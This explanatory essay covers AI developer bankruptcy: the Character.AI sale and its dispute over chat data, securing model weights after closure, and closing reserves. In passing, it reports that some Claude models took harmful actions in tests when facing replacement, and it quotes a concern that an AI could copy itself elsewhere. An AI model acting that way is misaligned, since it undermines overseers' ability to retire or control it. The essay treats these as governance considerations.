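Disney insisted on bankruptcy because of Character.AI's shrinking cash and growing legal risks, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. If a company near insolvency sells cheaply, its creditors may later sue to undo the deal or make the buyer pay. A court order largely removes that risk. Google made its 2024 deal without going through a court and was later sued over a teenager's suicide. The draft order for Disney's purchase leaves the lawsuits with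 Character.AI and declares that the deal isn't a merger.

Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million. CNA reported that its bid is worth $32 million when other benefits to Character.AI are included. A rival, Immersive Holdings LLC, will be entitled to buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

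For users, this was the main benefit of the bankruptcy. Outside court, buyers had stayed away because they feared lawsuits. Once a judge could separate the app from past legal claims, at least two companies wanted it. The low price must have helped too. In 2025 the company had still been seeking investment at a valuation above $1 billion.

Creditors did less well, because the two cash prices come to $44.7 million and Character.AI estimated its debts at $50 million to $100 million. The sales would cover between 45% and 89% of those debts, before subtracting losses during the case and the fees of lawyers and bankers. How to divide the money is left to a later plan, which creditors vote on. Consent requires more than half of them by number and two-thirds by the amount owed, according to the Delaware Bar Foundation.

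### The staff who went to Disney

By late summer 2026, so many employees were leaving that managers feared the company might not survive. Its lawyer, Erin Fay, told the court that employees liked the product and its users but had "lost faith in the company's trajectory", according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. In September the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, became Disney's first chief technology officer. Disney then hired most of the other employees and let them keep working on Character.AI during the sale.

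Disney took 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is roughly $900,000 a year for each employee, and the total is nine times the price of the license. Laughing Place's *After Hiring its CEO, Disney is Spending $60 million on Character.ai Employees* relays a report of another $30 million for those who stay.

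The states argue that the hiring put other bidders at a disadvantage, since they could buy the technology but not hire the people who understood it. They also say that Disney had secured the sale before the case began (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). The sale notice gives this some support by listing an exclusivity and prepayment agreement between the two companies, and nobody outbid Disney for its license.

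However, employees are free to take a better job, and a company can't sell them to pay its creditors. Many of these people would probably have gone to several different employers, as the best staff of failing Swedish firms did, and none of those employers would have lent them back. Disney's license is also non-exclusive, so Character.AI could sell the same technology again along with the platform. The bidding for the platform suggests that the hiring didn't ruin the auction, though it may well have lowered the price.

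The agreement with Disney was supposed to help Character.AI "safely operate" its platform for a limited time, according to a company news release quoted in PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). So the people who looked after the safeguards during the case may have worked for a company that did not want the app. Neither company has published how many of the 66 people who moved worked on safety, or how quickly Character.AI answered abuse reports before and after the move. The app's survival is good evidence that the servers had enough staff, but it is not evidence about the filters.

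The period after the sale is more worrying. Disney's license includes the systems for moderating chats and estimating users' ages, and the platform can keep using its own copies, but someone has to update them. The states found that the contract requires Smirks and Pangs to hire only one person, Character.AI's top lawyer. It could also hire the remaining 20 employees or recruit others. It has good reason to hire engineers if it wants a working app, but less reason to hire people who study how teenagers get around an age check.

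Alaska's acting attorney general, Cori Mills, warned that the limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A company that has paid $24.7 million for an app with falling use will be tempted to loosen those limits to win back users.

### Who gets the chats

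If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal data to outsiders, the court can approve a sale that departs from the policy only after a hearing at which nobody shows that the sale would break another law. The US Trustee must also first appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge. Congress wrote this rule in 2005 with customer lists in mind. It defines personal information mainly by details such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, so it does not clearly cover intimate conversations.

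Character.AI's privacy policy was ambiguous. It allowed the company to disclose information in a sale of its assets, but elsewhere the company stated that it didn't sell personal information for money. A chatbot posing as a therapist had also promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". According to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the US Trustee objected that nobody had warned users that their conversations might be sold.

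*Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that on November 17 Judge Shannon ordered the appointment of an ombudsman with a narrower task than the states had wanted. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson the next day. That left 15 days until the sale hearing as then scheduled, about twice the legal minimum of seven. In that time Thomson had to examine what the company had promised, what the data contained and what a buyer might do with it. An ombudsman can't veto a sale, and the fee comes out of the money for creditors.

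In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had already set nine conditions for any buyer. WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data* (2026) reported that these included letting users see and delete their information before a sale and having the court limit how a buyer could use private conversations. In November, Character.AI filed a 48-page standard contract for bidders that contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The contract offered the assets "as is" and didn't count investigations by attorneys general as a problem serious enough to let a buyer withdraw.

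The choice of Smirks and Pangs made the states angrier. The company had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it, and the contract named no parent or investors. Foreign investors could take part as long as Character.AI knew who they were. On November 20 a group that had grown to 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, they objected in particular that:

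- the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged;
- the buyer would not have to honor the old privacy policy or users' requests for deletion;
- the buyer could sell the data again without telling users or the court;
- bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not.

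They argue that a company in bankruptcy must still manage its property as state law requires. Athrappully (2026) reports in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information* that they also rely on the federal law that protects the data of children under 13.

Character.AI first asked to keep the backer's name secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal investment plans, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). It relented within days. *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* (Russ, 2026) reports that on November 24 the judge said he would approve the opening bid, now that a filing had named the backer as an affiliate of the private equity firm Octave. The states lost their challenge to the bidder, but they could now investigate its backer.

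After the auction, the company told its critics that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs would run the app, and that the chats would move with it so that people could continue their conversations. The buyer would not receive accounts or data from users under 18.

That exclusion deals with the states' most serious complaint, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The 2.1 million figure counts people who gave a minor's age when they registered (Infobae, 2026). A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be in the adult group, unless the company detected the false age through its age estimates. The excluded data also stays with a company that will soon have few staff and no business, and someone there will have to delete it or guard it.

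The company's point about adults is reasonable. Many users have spent years building their characters and would be furious to lose them. A buyer in the same business is also easier to justify than an unrelated buyer of data, as Crowell & Moring point out. But continuity is a reason to transfer the chats of people who come back, not those of someone who tried the app for a week in 2023. The court could let the buyer open an old account only when its owner signs in and accepts the new terms, and order the rest deleted after, say, six months.

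Buyers tend to resist having to get customers' consent. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, the ombudsman recommended asking customers for consent before Barnes & Noble received their data. Barnes & Noble replied that this would destroy the value of the deal. Asking for consent should reduce the value of a chatbot less, since users have to sign in anyway and could be asked then.

Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains its models on users' conversations. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. The states want the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive chats. They cite the cases of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and Everalbum, a photo app, in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy algorithms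 as well as data.

Both of those companies settled outside bankruptcy, so the cases show what a regulator can obtain but don't bind Judge Shannon. An order to destroy the models might also leave the buyer with nothing to run. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from. If the records are good, the court could exclude only some of the models. The buyer is taking a legal risk if they are poor, and a "free and clear" order may not remove it, because a regulator could object to the buyer's own use of the models after the sale.

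Users abroad have had little part in this process, though developing economies account for 55% of the app's downloads, according to Infobae. An official in Kenya said that Kenyan law still applies to a foreign platform, and the head of an Indian campaign group wants users to have notice and a chance to delete their data before a new owner takes over. Users anywhere can export or delete their data while the present company still runs the app. For those who don't want a new owner to have their chats, deleting them is safer than waiting for the court.

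### The comparison with 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar dispute in 2025. The drug company Regeneron won the auction for the company in May with a $256 million bid and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. More than two dozen states sued anyway. The court reopened the bidding, and a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. The nonprofit promised better privacy policies and said customers could still delete their data.

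Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale of 23andMe in June 2025 because it transferred customer data "only in a technical sense", according to KIOS's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025). Management, policies and security would stay the same. Five states, including California and Texas, still opposed the sale.

Character.AI is asking for much the same treatment, but its case is weaker. Customers of 23andMe knew who Wojcicki was, and about 80% of them had agreed to the use of their data in research. Smirks and Pangs has no record, and most of the people who ran Character.AI now work for Disney. The 23andMe sale does undermine the claim that strict privacy terms drive buyers away, since creditors received $49 million more from the bidder with the stronger privacy promises. But few founders have both that much money and that much attachment to their company, and Character.AI's founders are at Google.

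State claims can also survive long after the sale. In 2026 a coalition of 42 states settled its bankruptcy claims over 23andMe's 2023 data breach for $150 million, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026).

### What the court had not decided by December 6

The judge had approved neither sale. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the states and the ombudsman asked for a seven-day delay of the hearing. The ombudsman works for neither side, so her support suggests that the timetable was too short and that the request was not just another attempt by the states to stop the sale.

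A week would cost about $2 million at the old rate of loss, and probably less now. That is a small price for checking millions of people's private conversations, provided the buyer doesn't withdraw and there is enough cash to cover the week.

Several other matters were unresolved. Disney and the former employees wanted releases that would protect them from lawsuits, but in November the judge had declined to approve these and postponed the decision. The states were negotiating a settlement over the chatbots' past behavior. Nobody had decided what would happen to the minors' data, whether the buyer must obey deletion requests, or how long Disney's staff would keep helping.

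The data questions are the most urgent, because an appeal can rarely undo a completed sale to an honest buyer. Any promise about chats or safeguards needs to be in the sale order before December 31, with someone named to check it, because users can do very little to enforce a statement about high standards on a company blog.

### Why a larger developer might fare differently

Character.AI could afford a two-and-a-half-month sale because it was small. OpenAI's cash loss in 2026 averages about $3.8 billion a month, or about $10 billion over 80 days. A lender might provide that much against valuable assets, but few lenders could, and most of those would be companies that already supply the developer or own part of it.

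A developer that sells API access might also lose customers faster than Character.AI would. Someone whose favorite character exists only on Character.AI has a reason to wait for the judge's decision, while a software company can switch to a competitor's API in the first week, and its engineers may have rehearsed the switch. By the day of the auction, the developer's business could be much smaller than when it filed for bankruptcy.

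A large developer would gain much more from the right to reject contracts. Compute commitments are its biggest fixed cost, and Chapter 11 is one of the few ways to escape them. Rejecting them would make the cloud companies its largest creditors, with a strong say in what happens next. Amazon and Google could vote on Anthropic's reorganization plan as creditors while also owning its shares, reselling its models and competing with it. A judge would have to examine closely whether they wanted the company to survive.

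A leading developer would also be harder to sell. An investment firm could buy Character.AI's platform for $24.7 million, but only a handful of companies could take over a leading developer, and competition authorities might block several of them. A bid from a shell company with secret foreign investors creates a privacy problem when the target is an entertainment app, but no government would let a bankruptcy judge alone decide whether such a company could buy the weights of a model that can find flaws in the world's software.

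## Keeping safeguards, weights and records secure after the money runs out

A model's weights work just as well after its developer closes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief who copied them would have none of the legal, commercial or reputational reasons for caution that restrain a developer. It reports that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known up to December 2025. A closed developer may have no security team, and the report warns that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers even with one on duty.

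### Five things that can happen to the weights

| Outcome | Security | Users | Later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Depends on the buyer | The service can continue | The buyer decides who may study the model |
| Transfer to a custodian | Good, if the custodian has the skill and money to guard them | The service ends but could return | Researchers can work under supervision |
| Deletion | Best, if it reaches every copy | The service can't return | Nobody can study the model again |
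| Public release | None, and nobody can reverse it | People with enough computers can run the model themselves | Anyone can study the model |
| Neglect | Worst, because copies remain and nobody watches them | The service stops without notice | The weights may leak or disappear by accident |

A developer that runs out of money can easily neglect the security of its model weights. A large developer keeps copies on the machines it uses for training, on servers at several cloud companies and in backups. When it stops paying, one supplier may delete its copy while another only suspends the account. Former engineers may still have working passwords. The developer should list every copy, and every account that can open one, while it still employs the people who know where the copies are and who has access. It can then delete all but one or two encrypted copies.

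A sale brings in money for creditors, so a bankruptcy trustee will usually prefer it. But the law firm Baker Donelson warns that the trustee may be unable to transfer fine-tuned weights without somebody's consent or a regulator's clearance. A developer may also have trained its model on licensed material, such as a news archive, under a contract that lets the owner end the license if the developer becomes insolvent. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* notes that courts have not decided whether the model then becomes unusable too.

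The buyer may have no track record in security, as with the new company due to receive Character.AI's models. The seller can set a security standard for the buyer before handing over the weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, contains a useful standard. It expects developers to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The seller should also let bidders test the model on the seller's machines instead of sending each bidder a copy.

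A custodian stores the weights without offering a service. It could be a university, a national laboratory, a nonprofit or a cloud company. It might keep one encrypted copy disconnected from the internet and split the key so that two organizations must agree before anyone can open the copy. A cloud company has the right skills but may compete with the developer, and a government laboratory may come under pressure to use the model in ways the developer had refused. The custody agreement should therefore list the permitted uses and name someone who can enforce it in court.

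Deleting a model's weights costs very little and ends the risk of theft, provided no copies remain. But it also destroys evidence that a family or a state suing the developer may need to show how the model behaved, and US courts can punish a company that destroys relevant evidence.

Anthropic has promised to keep its old models. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which the company announced in November 2025, it undertook to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of those it uses heavily inside the company. It gave four reasons:

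- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- More speculatively, models might have interests that matter morally.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". A company in Chapter 11 still exists, so the promise would presumably continue through a reorganization. After a liquidation, nobody would have to keep it. Anthropic called preservation a small and low-cost step, so it could probably afford to name a custodian now and prepay for some years of storage. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

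*Model weight preservation* quotes Olle Häggström's objection that keeping the weights of a model that turns out to have extremely dangerous abilities may be reckless, because someone could steal them or the AI could copy itself elsewhere. According to the essay, storage would also probably do little for a model's welfare, just as preserving a person's DNA would not keep that person alive. If so, the case for keeping a closed developer's weights has to rest mainly on their value for research and as evidence.

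If a developer releases a large model's weights publicly, few users could run the model themselves, and everyone else would be exposed to whatever it can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from models with public weights. It also cites a 2024 US government report, which found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. That conclusion was about models in general, but a closing developer can check the test results for its own model.

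Releasing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download a more capable one. The European code exempts such models from its security commitment. The comparison should cover dangerous skills as well as general ability, because a model that is mediocre overall may be unusually good at biology.

The same comparison suggests when custody can end. A model that is dangerous today may be ordinary in two or three years, and guarding it would then protect nobody. For a capable model without a suitable buyer, the best plan is probably custody for a fixed time, followed by a review and deletion by default unless someone agrees to pay for longer. Without a default, the custodian could also run out of money and leave the weights neglected.

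### What California and the EU require

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its stricter duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

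These duties end when revenue falls, but with a delay. Suppose a developer earns $900 million in 2026 and $400 million in 2027. The stricter duties would apply until the end of 2027. If the developer closed its service in July 2027 and stored the weights for two years, SB 53 would not require it to follow a security framework for the last 18 months of storage.

Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that had closed and then learned of a theft might therefore not have to report it until it had caused death or injury. Even then, the civil penalty described in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, up to $1 million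 per violation, applies to large frontier developers.

The duties may not follow the weights to a new owner either. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a buyer or custodian that only stores one seems to fall outside the definition. If a large company bought the whole developer, the two companies' combined revenue would count and the stricter duties could continue. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after. It could recommend covering anyone who holds the weights of a frontier model, whatever their revenue.

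*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that an employer uses to choose among job applicants, to keep its technical documents available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the provider or its EU representative goes bankrupt or stops operating before then, the documents must remain available under conditions set by the member state where it is established. One country might require a deposit with a public archive, while another might rely on the liquidator. The rule starts to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It does not cover weights, and a general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system.

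The European code goes further on weights. Developers that sign it agree to protect a model until its weights are public or "securely deleted", with no exception for companies whose revenue has fallen. They also agree to report a theft of weights within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if the theft has hurt no one. They must keep incident records for at least five years and documents on the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten.

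These are sensible periods, but the commitments on security and records name nobody to take over if the signatory no longer exists. The code also requires signatories to give their risk staff adequate money and computing power, which an insolvent company can't do. The developer could solve part of the problem by depositing its test results and incident records with an archive before it closes. A few terabytes of documents cost little to store for ten years, but that alone doesn't justify archiving private chats. Somebody also has to sort the documents first because, as Spencer Fane warns, a company's files almost always contain confidential legal advice and other firms' trade secrets.

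### Whether a bankrupt company can walk away

US bankruptcy law normally lets a trustee abandon property that is worth little or costs too much to keep. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil processor, had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals at sites in New York and New Jersey, some of it in leaking containers. When the trustee abandoned the New York site, the guards left and the fire-suppression system was shut down. The state then spent about $2.5 million cleaning up the site.

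The court ruled by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Unguarded weights resemble Quanta's unguarded oil in some ways, but a state that relied on the case would face three difficulties:

- It would need a law that the trustee was about to break. SB 53 comes closest, but its framework duty may have lapsed and it has no rule that an owner must guard weights until their deletion.
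- It would need an identified hazard. The court described its exception as narrow and said it did not cover laws unrelated to imminent and identifiable harm. A leaking drum is easy to show a judge, while a theft that might happen next year is not. Test results showing that the model can help people make weapons would strengthen the case, which is another reason to keep them.
- It would need money. A judge can forbid a trustee to dismiss the guards, but cannot pay them. In 1988 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt fertilizer company abandon a contaminated plant, partly because it had no free funds and the danger was not imminent.

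A trustee can remove the danger from weights by deleting them, which costs much less than cleaning up contaminated land. A judge could therefore require an independent expert to confirm that the known copies are gone before the trustee stops paying for storage. No court has yet applied *Midlantic* to a model's weights, so a developer should not count on a judge doing this.

### Gaps in company policies and proposed laws

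METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies cover weight security, nine include conditions for stopping a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development. Those conditions concern dangerous abilities that the developer can't yet control. Closure for lack of money is not among the nine common elements METR identified, though an individual policy may cover it. Some policies have changed since the comparison. Anthropic, for example, updated its policy in February 2026, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*.

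This omission is odd, because running out of money is one of the more predictable reasons a safety policy might fail. A developer could fix it with a page stating who will be responsible for the weights after closure, where the weights will go and which account will pay for this.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require developers to secure unreleased weights and to report unauthorized access to sensitive ones. That would improve on SB 53, because developers would have to report a theft even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The proposal has no provision for a developer that goes out of business. It would also override state laws on the same risks, so a state might be unable to add such a provision itself.

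*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government examiners inspect developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They might notice that a developer was losing its security staff. But the plan covers only companies that have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. A developer in trouble is likely to cut training spending early, so the plan could stop covering it within a year, even though it still held the same dangerous model.

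ARI would also let the government halt dangerous activities or recall a model in an emergency, for 72 hours at first and longer if it goes to court. That could stop a reckless sale or release, but it would not provide anyone to guard the weights afterwards. Unlike OpenAI, ARI would leave states free to set stricter rules.

Congress is considering its own bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. A duty to protect weights will survive a developer's closure only if the final text applies it to whoever holds the weights, regardless of their revenue or recent spending on training. The duty should pass to any buyer or custodian, and the law should require the developer to set money aside for it. A power to block the release of dangerous models would not keep the weights secure after a closure, because the developer would not be trying to release a model.

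### Why liability does not solve the problem

SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so people harmed by the use of a stolen model would have to rely on general law. As in the earlier example of releasing a model without testing it, the threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only while it has money to lose.

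The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than it owns, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount. In simplified form, suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁. If the accident would do harm H and the company has assets A, the precaution is worthwhile for society when:

c < (p₀ − p₁) × H

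The company gains from it only when:

c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(A, H)

For example, suppose two years of custody cost $12 million and reduce the chance of a theft that does $1 billion of harm from 5% to 1%. Custody then prevents $40 million of expected harm, well over its cost. A developer with $2 billion would pay for it, because it would save the same $40 million in expected damages. A developer with $100 million left can't pay more than that in damages, so it would save only $4 million and would not pay for custody. At these figures, liability gives a developer enough financial reason to pay for custody only if it has more than $300 million.

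Shavell also showed that such companies have little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. So a developer in financial trouble is unlikely to arrange enough protection voluntarily, and someone has to require it while the company is still healthy.

### Bonds, insurance and separate funds

A surety bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay if a company doesn't carry out a duty. The company pays a yearly fee and has to repay the insurer for any claim it pays, so the insurer has a reason to check the company's finances and safety record, and to charge risky companies more or refuse them.

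Texas offers good evidence that bonds can change behavior. Oil producers there are supposed to plug old wells, which can otherwise pollute groundwater, but small producers sometimes went bankrupt and left the job to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require bonds from nearly all of them. A producer could cover all its wells with one bond, set at $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

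Judson Boomhower studied the results in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). The number of unplugged wells that producers abandoned fell by about 70%, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. About one in twenty producers left the industry almost at once, mostly small firms with poor environmental records. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production.

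The bonds achieved this even though many were too small to pay for plugging all of a producer's wells. One likely reason is that producers with a bad record found it harder to get a bond at all. Texas had decades of records on how often wells leak and what they cost to plug, but there are no comparable records for AI developers. An insurer can estimate the cost of storing weights, but would have to guess at the harm from a theft.

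*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposed that developers who release weights or fail to secure them be liable once the damage exceeds a certain level. It also proposed requiring those who release weights to buy insurance, priced according to what the model can do in biology. Developers would then pay independent testers to show insurers that their models are safe. For a closing developer, the policy would have to be paid for in advance and cover claims made years later. Insurance compensates people who are harmed, but it doesn't pay for security unless the insurer decides that doing so would cost less than paying claims.

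A separate fund is the most direct remedy because it pays for the work itself. The US nuclear industry has used such funds for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to show that they will have enough money to dismantle their reactors. For the largest reactors, the minimum is $105 million or $135 million in 1986 prices, depending on the design, and the commission adjusts it for rising costs. Most owners pay into a trust outside their control during the reactor's working life and report on it at least every two years. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, and its decommissioning money stayed in trust both times.

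A reactor can operate for 40 years or more, which gives the fund time to grow. An AI developer may fail within five years of being founded, so it would have to pay in much faster or combine a small fund with a bond. But it would also need far less money, because guarding a few encrypted copies costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to dismantle a reactor.

### How large a closing reserve should be

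A closing reserve is money that a developer sets aside in advance for its wind-down and for the safety work that must continue afterwards. Take the invented developer whose cash runs out in month nine as its customers leave. Suppose it wants three months of reduced service so that customers can move, followed by 24 months of custody for the weights and records:

3 × $30 million + 24 × $0.5 million = $102 million

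During the three months, the developer stops training and takes no new customers, but keeps the servers, filters and abuse team running. In the custody period, $300,000 a month could pay ten people to handle security, records and legal requests, and the other $200,000 could cover storage, outside inspections and lawyers.

The developer has $105.9 million at the end of month seven and $47.2 million a month later, so it must start closing by the end of month seven. It would then have only $3.9 million to spare, about two days of losses at month eight's rate. An ordinary runway calculation would still show 1.8 months of cash at that point.

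The date depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Reserve needed | Latest start of closure | Cash at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $102 million | End of month 7 | $106 million |
| Custody lasts 48 months | $114 million | End of month 6 | $160 million |
| Reduced service costs $45 million a month | $147 million | End of month 6 | $160 million |
| Customers get six months to move | $192 million | End of month 5 | $208 million |
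| The developer cuts fixed costs by $20 million a month from month one | $102 million | End of month 20 | $113 million |

The $30 million is the least certain figure. In month seven the developer spends about $105 million, much of it under contracts it can't easily leave. It can cut its spending to $30 million only if its suppliers agree or a bankruptcy court lets it reject the contracts. A developer should negotiate shutdown terms with its cloud companies when it signs, because it will have little to offer them later.

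Custody accounts for only 12% of the reserve, so a developer that can't afford the whole sum could at least protect the money for the weights. Customers who lose their service suddenly will be angry and may lose money, but they can take some precautions of their own, unlike the people a stolen model might harm.

### The cost, and who else may claim the money

Before its customers start leaving, the developer has $400 million and loses $20 million a month, so locking up $102 million in a reserve cuts its runway from 20 months to about 15. If customers judged the developer by the cash it was free to spend, they would also leave faster once trouble began, and that cash would run out during month seven.

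That is less of a loss than it seems, because a board that stopped at the last safe moment would also start closing at the end of month seven. The reserve mostly prevents the board from risking the closing money in months eight and nine. It may also reassure some customers, who would know that, whatever happened, they had three months to move.

Small developers have a stronger objection. A startup with $10 million in the bank could not set aside even the $12 million for custody, and investors would hesitate to provide money the company could never spend on its product. If every developer had to hold a reserve, the largest companies would face fewer competitors. In Texas, the small producers that left tended to have poor records, but a new AI developer has hardly any record for an insurer to judge.

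A rule could avoid most of this by covering only models that are both dangerous and more capable than anything already public. Few small developers have such a model, but those that do should not be exempt simply because they are small. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. A small developer could also choose a cheaper plan, in which it pays an outside company a modest fee in advance and authorizes it to delete every copy of the model if the developer closes. The developer would need a much smaller reserve, but would give up the chance of later research and perhaps some sale value.

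If the reserve is in the developer's ordinary bank account, it belongs to the company and will go to creditors like any other cash. A lender with rights over that account could take it sooner, as Builder.ai's lender did. Money in a properly drafted trust for someone else's benefit generally stays outside the bankruptcy. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the custodian directly, can also work.

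A bankruptcy trustee can try to recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before filing, and state laws often allow longer. If the developer creates the trust in its last month, suppliers will argue that this put money owed to them out of reach. The trust is much safer if the developer sets it up while solvent, in exchange for a clear duty by the custodian, and tells its lenders. A law requiring the reserve would protect it further.

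Unpaid staff and suppliers may reasonably ask why guarding a model should come before paying them. Lenders and large suppliers who know about the reserve can allow for it in their prices, but an engineer who is owed a month's salary can't. The reserve should therefore include the final pay of the people who carry out the closure. It also needs a rule for unspent money. If the developer deletes the weights after 12 months instead of 24, about $6 million will remain, which the trust can return to creditors.

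## Whether and how governments should support a failing developer

When a developer fails without a closing reserve, the government may have to decide whether to pay for the work that has to continue. It can pay for that work without rescuing the company, as the UK did after the contractor Carillion and the energy supplier Bulb collapsed. In the United States, the debate over government support for AI companies has mostly been about bailouts, which also protect a company's owners or lenders. The White House ruled out a bailout in November 2025 and had not reversed that position by early December 2026, although the president has talked about taking shares in AI companies.

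### The test a government should apply

| Question | What officials need to find out | When the answer favors public money |
|---|---|---|
| Who would a sudden stop harm? | Which hospitals, utilities and emergency services use the model, and which of them have a fallback | People would lose something essential and had no way to prepare |
| How fast could they switch? | Results of customers' own drills, and how much spare computing rivals have | Moving would take longer than the developer's cash will last |
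| Do the weights or safeguards pose a public risk? | Test results for dangerous abilities, and where every copy of the weights is | The model is more dangerous than anything already public, and no solvent company will guard it |
| Does the developer lack cash or a viable business? | Whether customers pay more than it costs to serve them and to keep the model competitive | The shortage is temporary, and private lenders have refused for reasons unrelated to the business |

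The answers to the first three questions can justify paying for a service or for guarding the weights, even if the business is hopeless. A loan to the company itself also requires a good answer to the fourth.

In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that a central bank should lend freely in a panic, at a high interest rate, to borrowers with good collateral. A bank can offer bonds or mortgages, but an AI developer has little comparable collateral because it rents most of its computers, its staff can leave, and its model loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one. A government that lends to a developer therefore takes a risk close to a shareholder's. It should ask why private investors, who have funded enormous losses in this industry, no longer want to fund this developer.

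An invented example shows how to use the first two questions to set a limit on spending. Suppose 500 hospitals and utilities use a developer's model. Each would lose $2 million if the service stopped overnight, but only $200,000 if given three months to move. At $100 million a month, keeping the service going for three months would cost $300 million and save these customers $900 million. A fourth month would cost another $100 million. If it saved each customer only $50,000 more, or $25 million in total, the government should stop after three.

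Each customer's share of the cost would be $600,000, a third of what that customer would save. If the customers had not agreed in advance to split the cost, the government could pay it and bill them afterwards.

Character.AI would probably not have qualified for government support under this test. Its users would have been upset to lose their characters, but hardly any essential service depended on the app, and the bankruptcy court found a bidder without public money. Minors' chats needed protection, but a court order can provide that much more cheaply than a rescue.

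### What each tool preserves and costs

| Tool | What it preserves | What the public may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | The company, including its owners' shares | Whatever the developer can't repay |
| Purchase commitment | Part of the developer's revenue | The price of services the government doesn't need |
| Equity stake | The company, with the public sharing any gain | The whole investment, and some independence as a regulator |
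| State-funded administrator | The service, while the owners lose control | Running losses until someone else takes over |
| Public takeover | The service, the weights and as many staff as will stay | All losses for as long as the government owns it |
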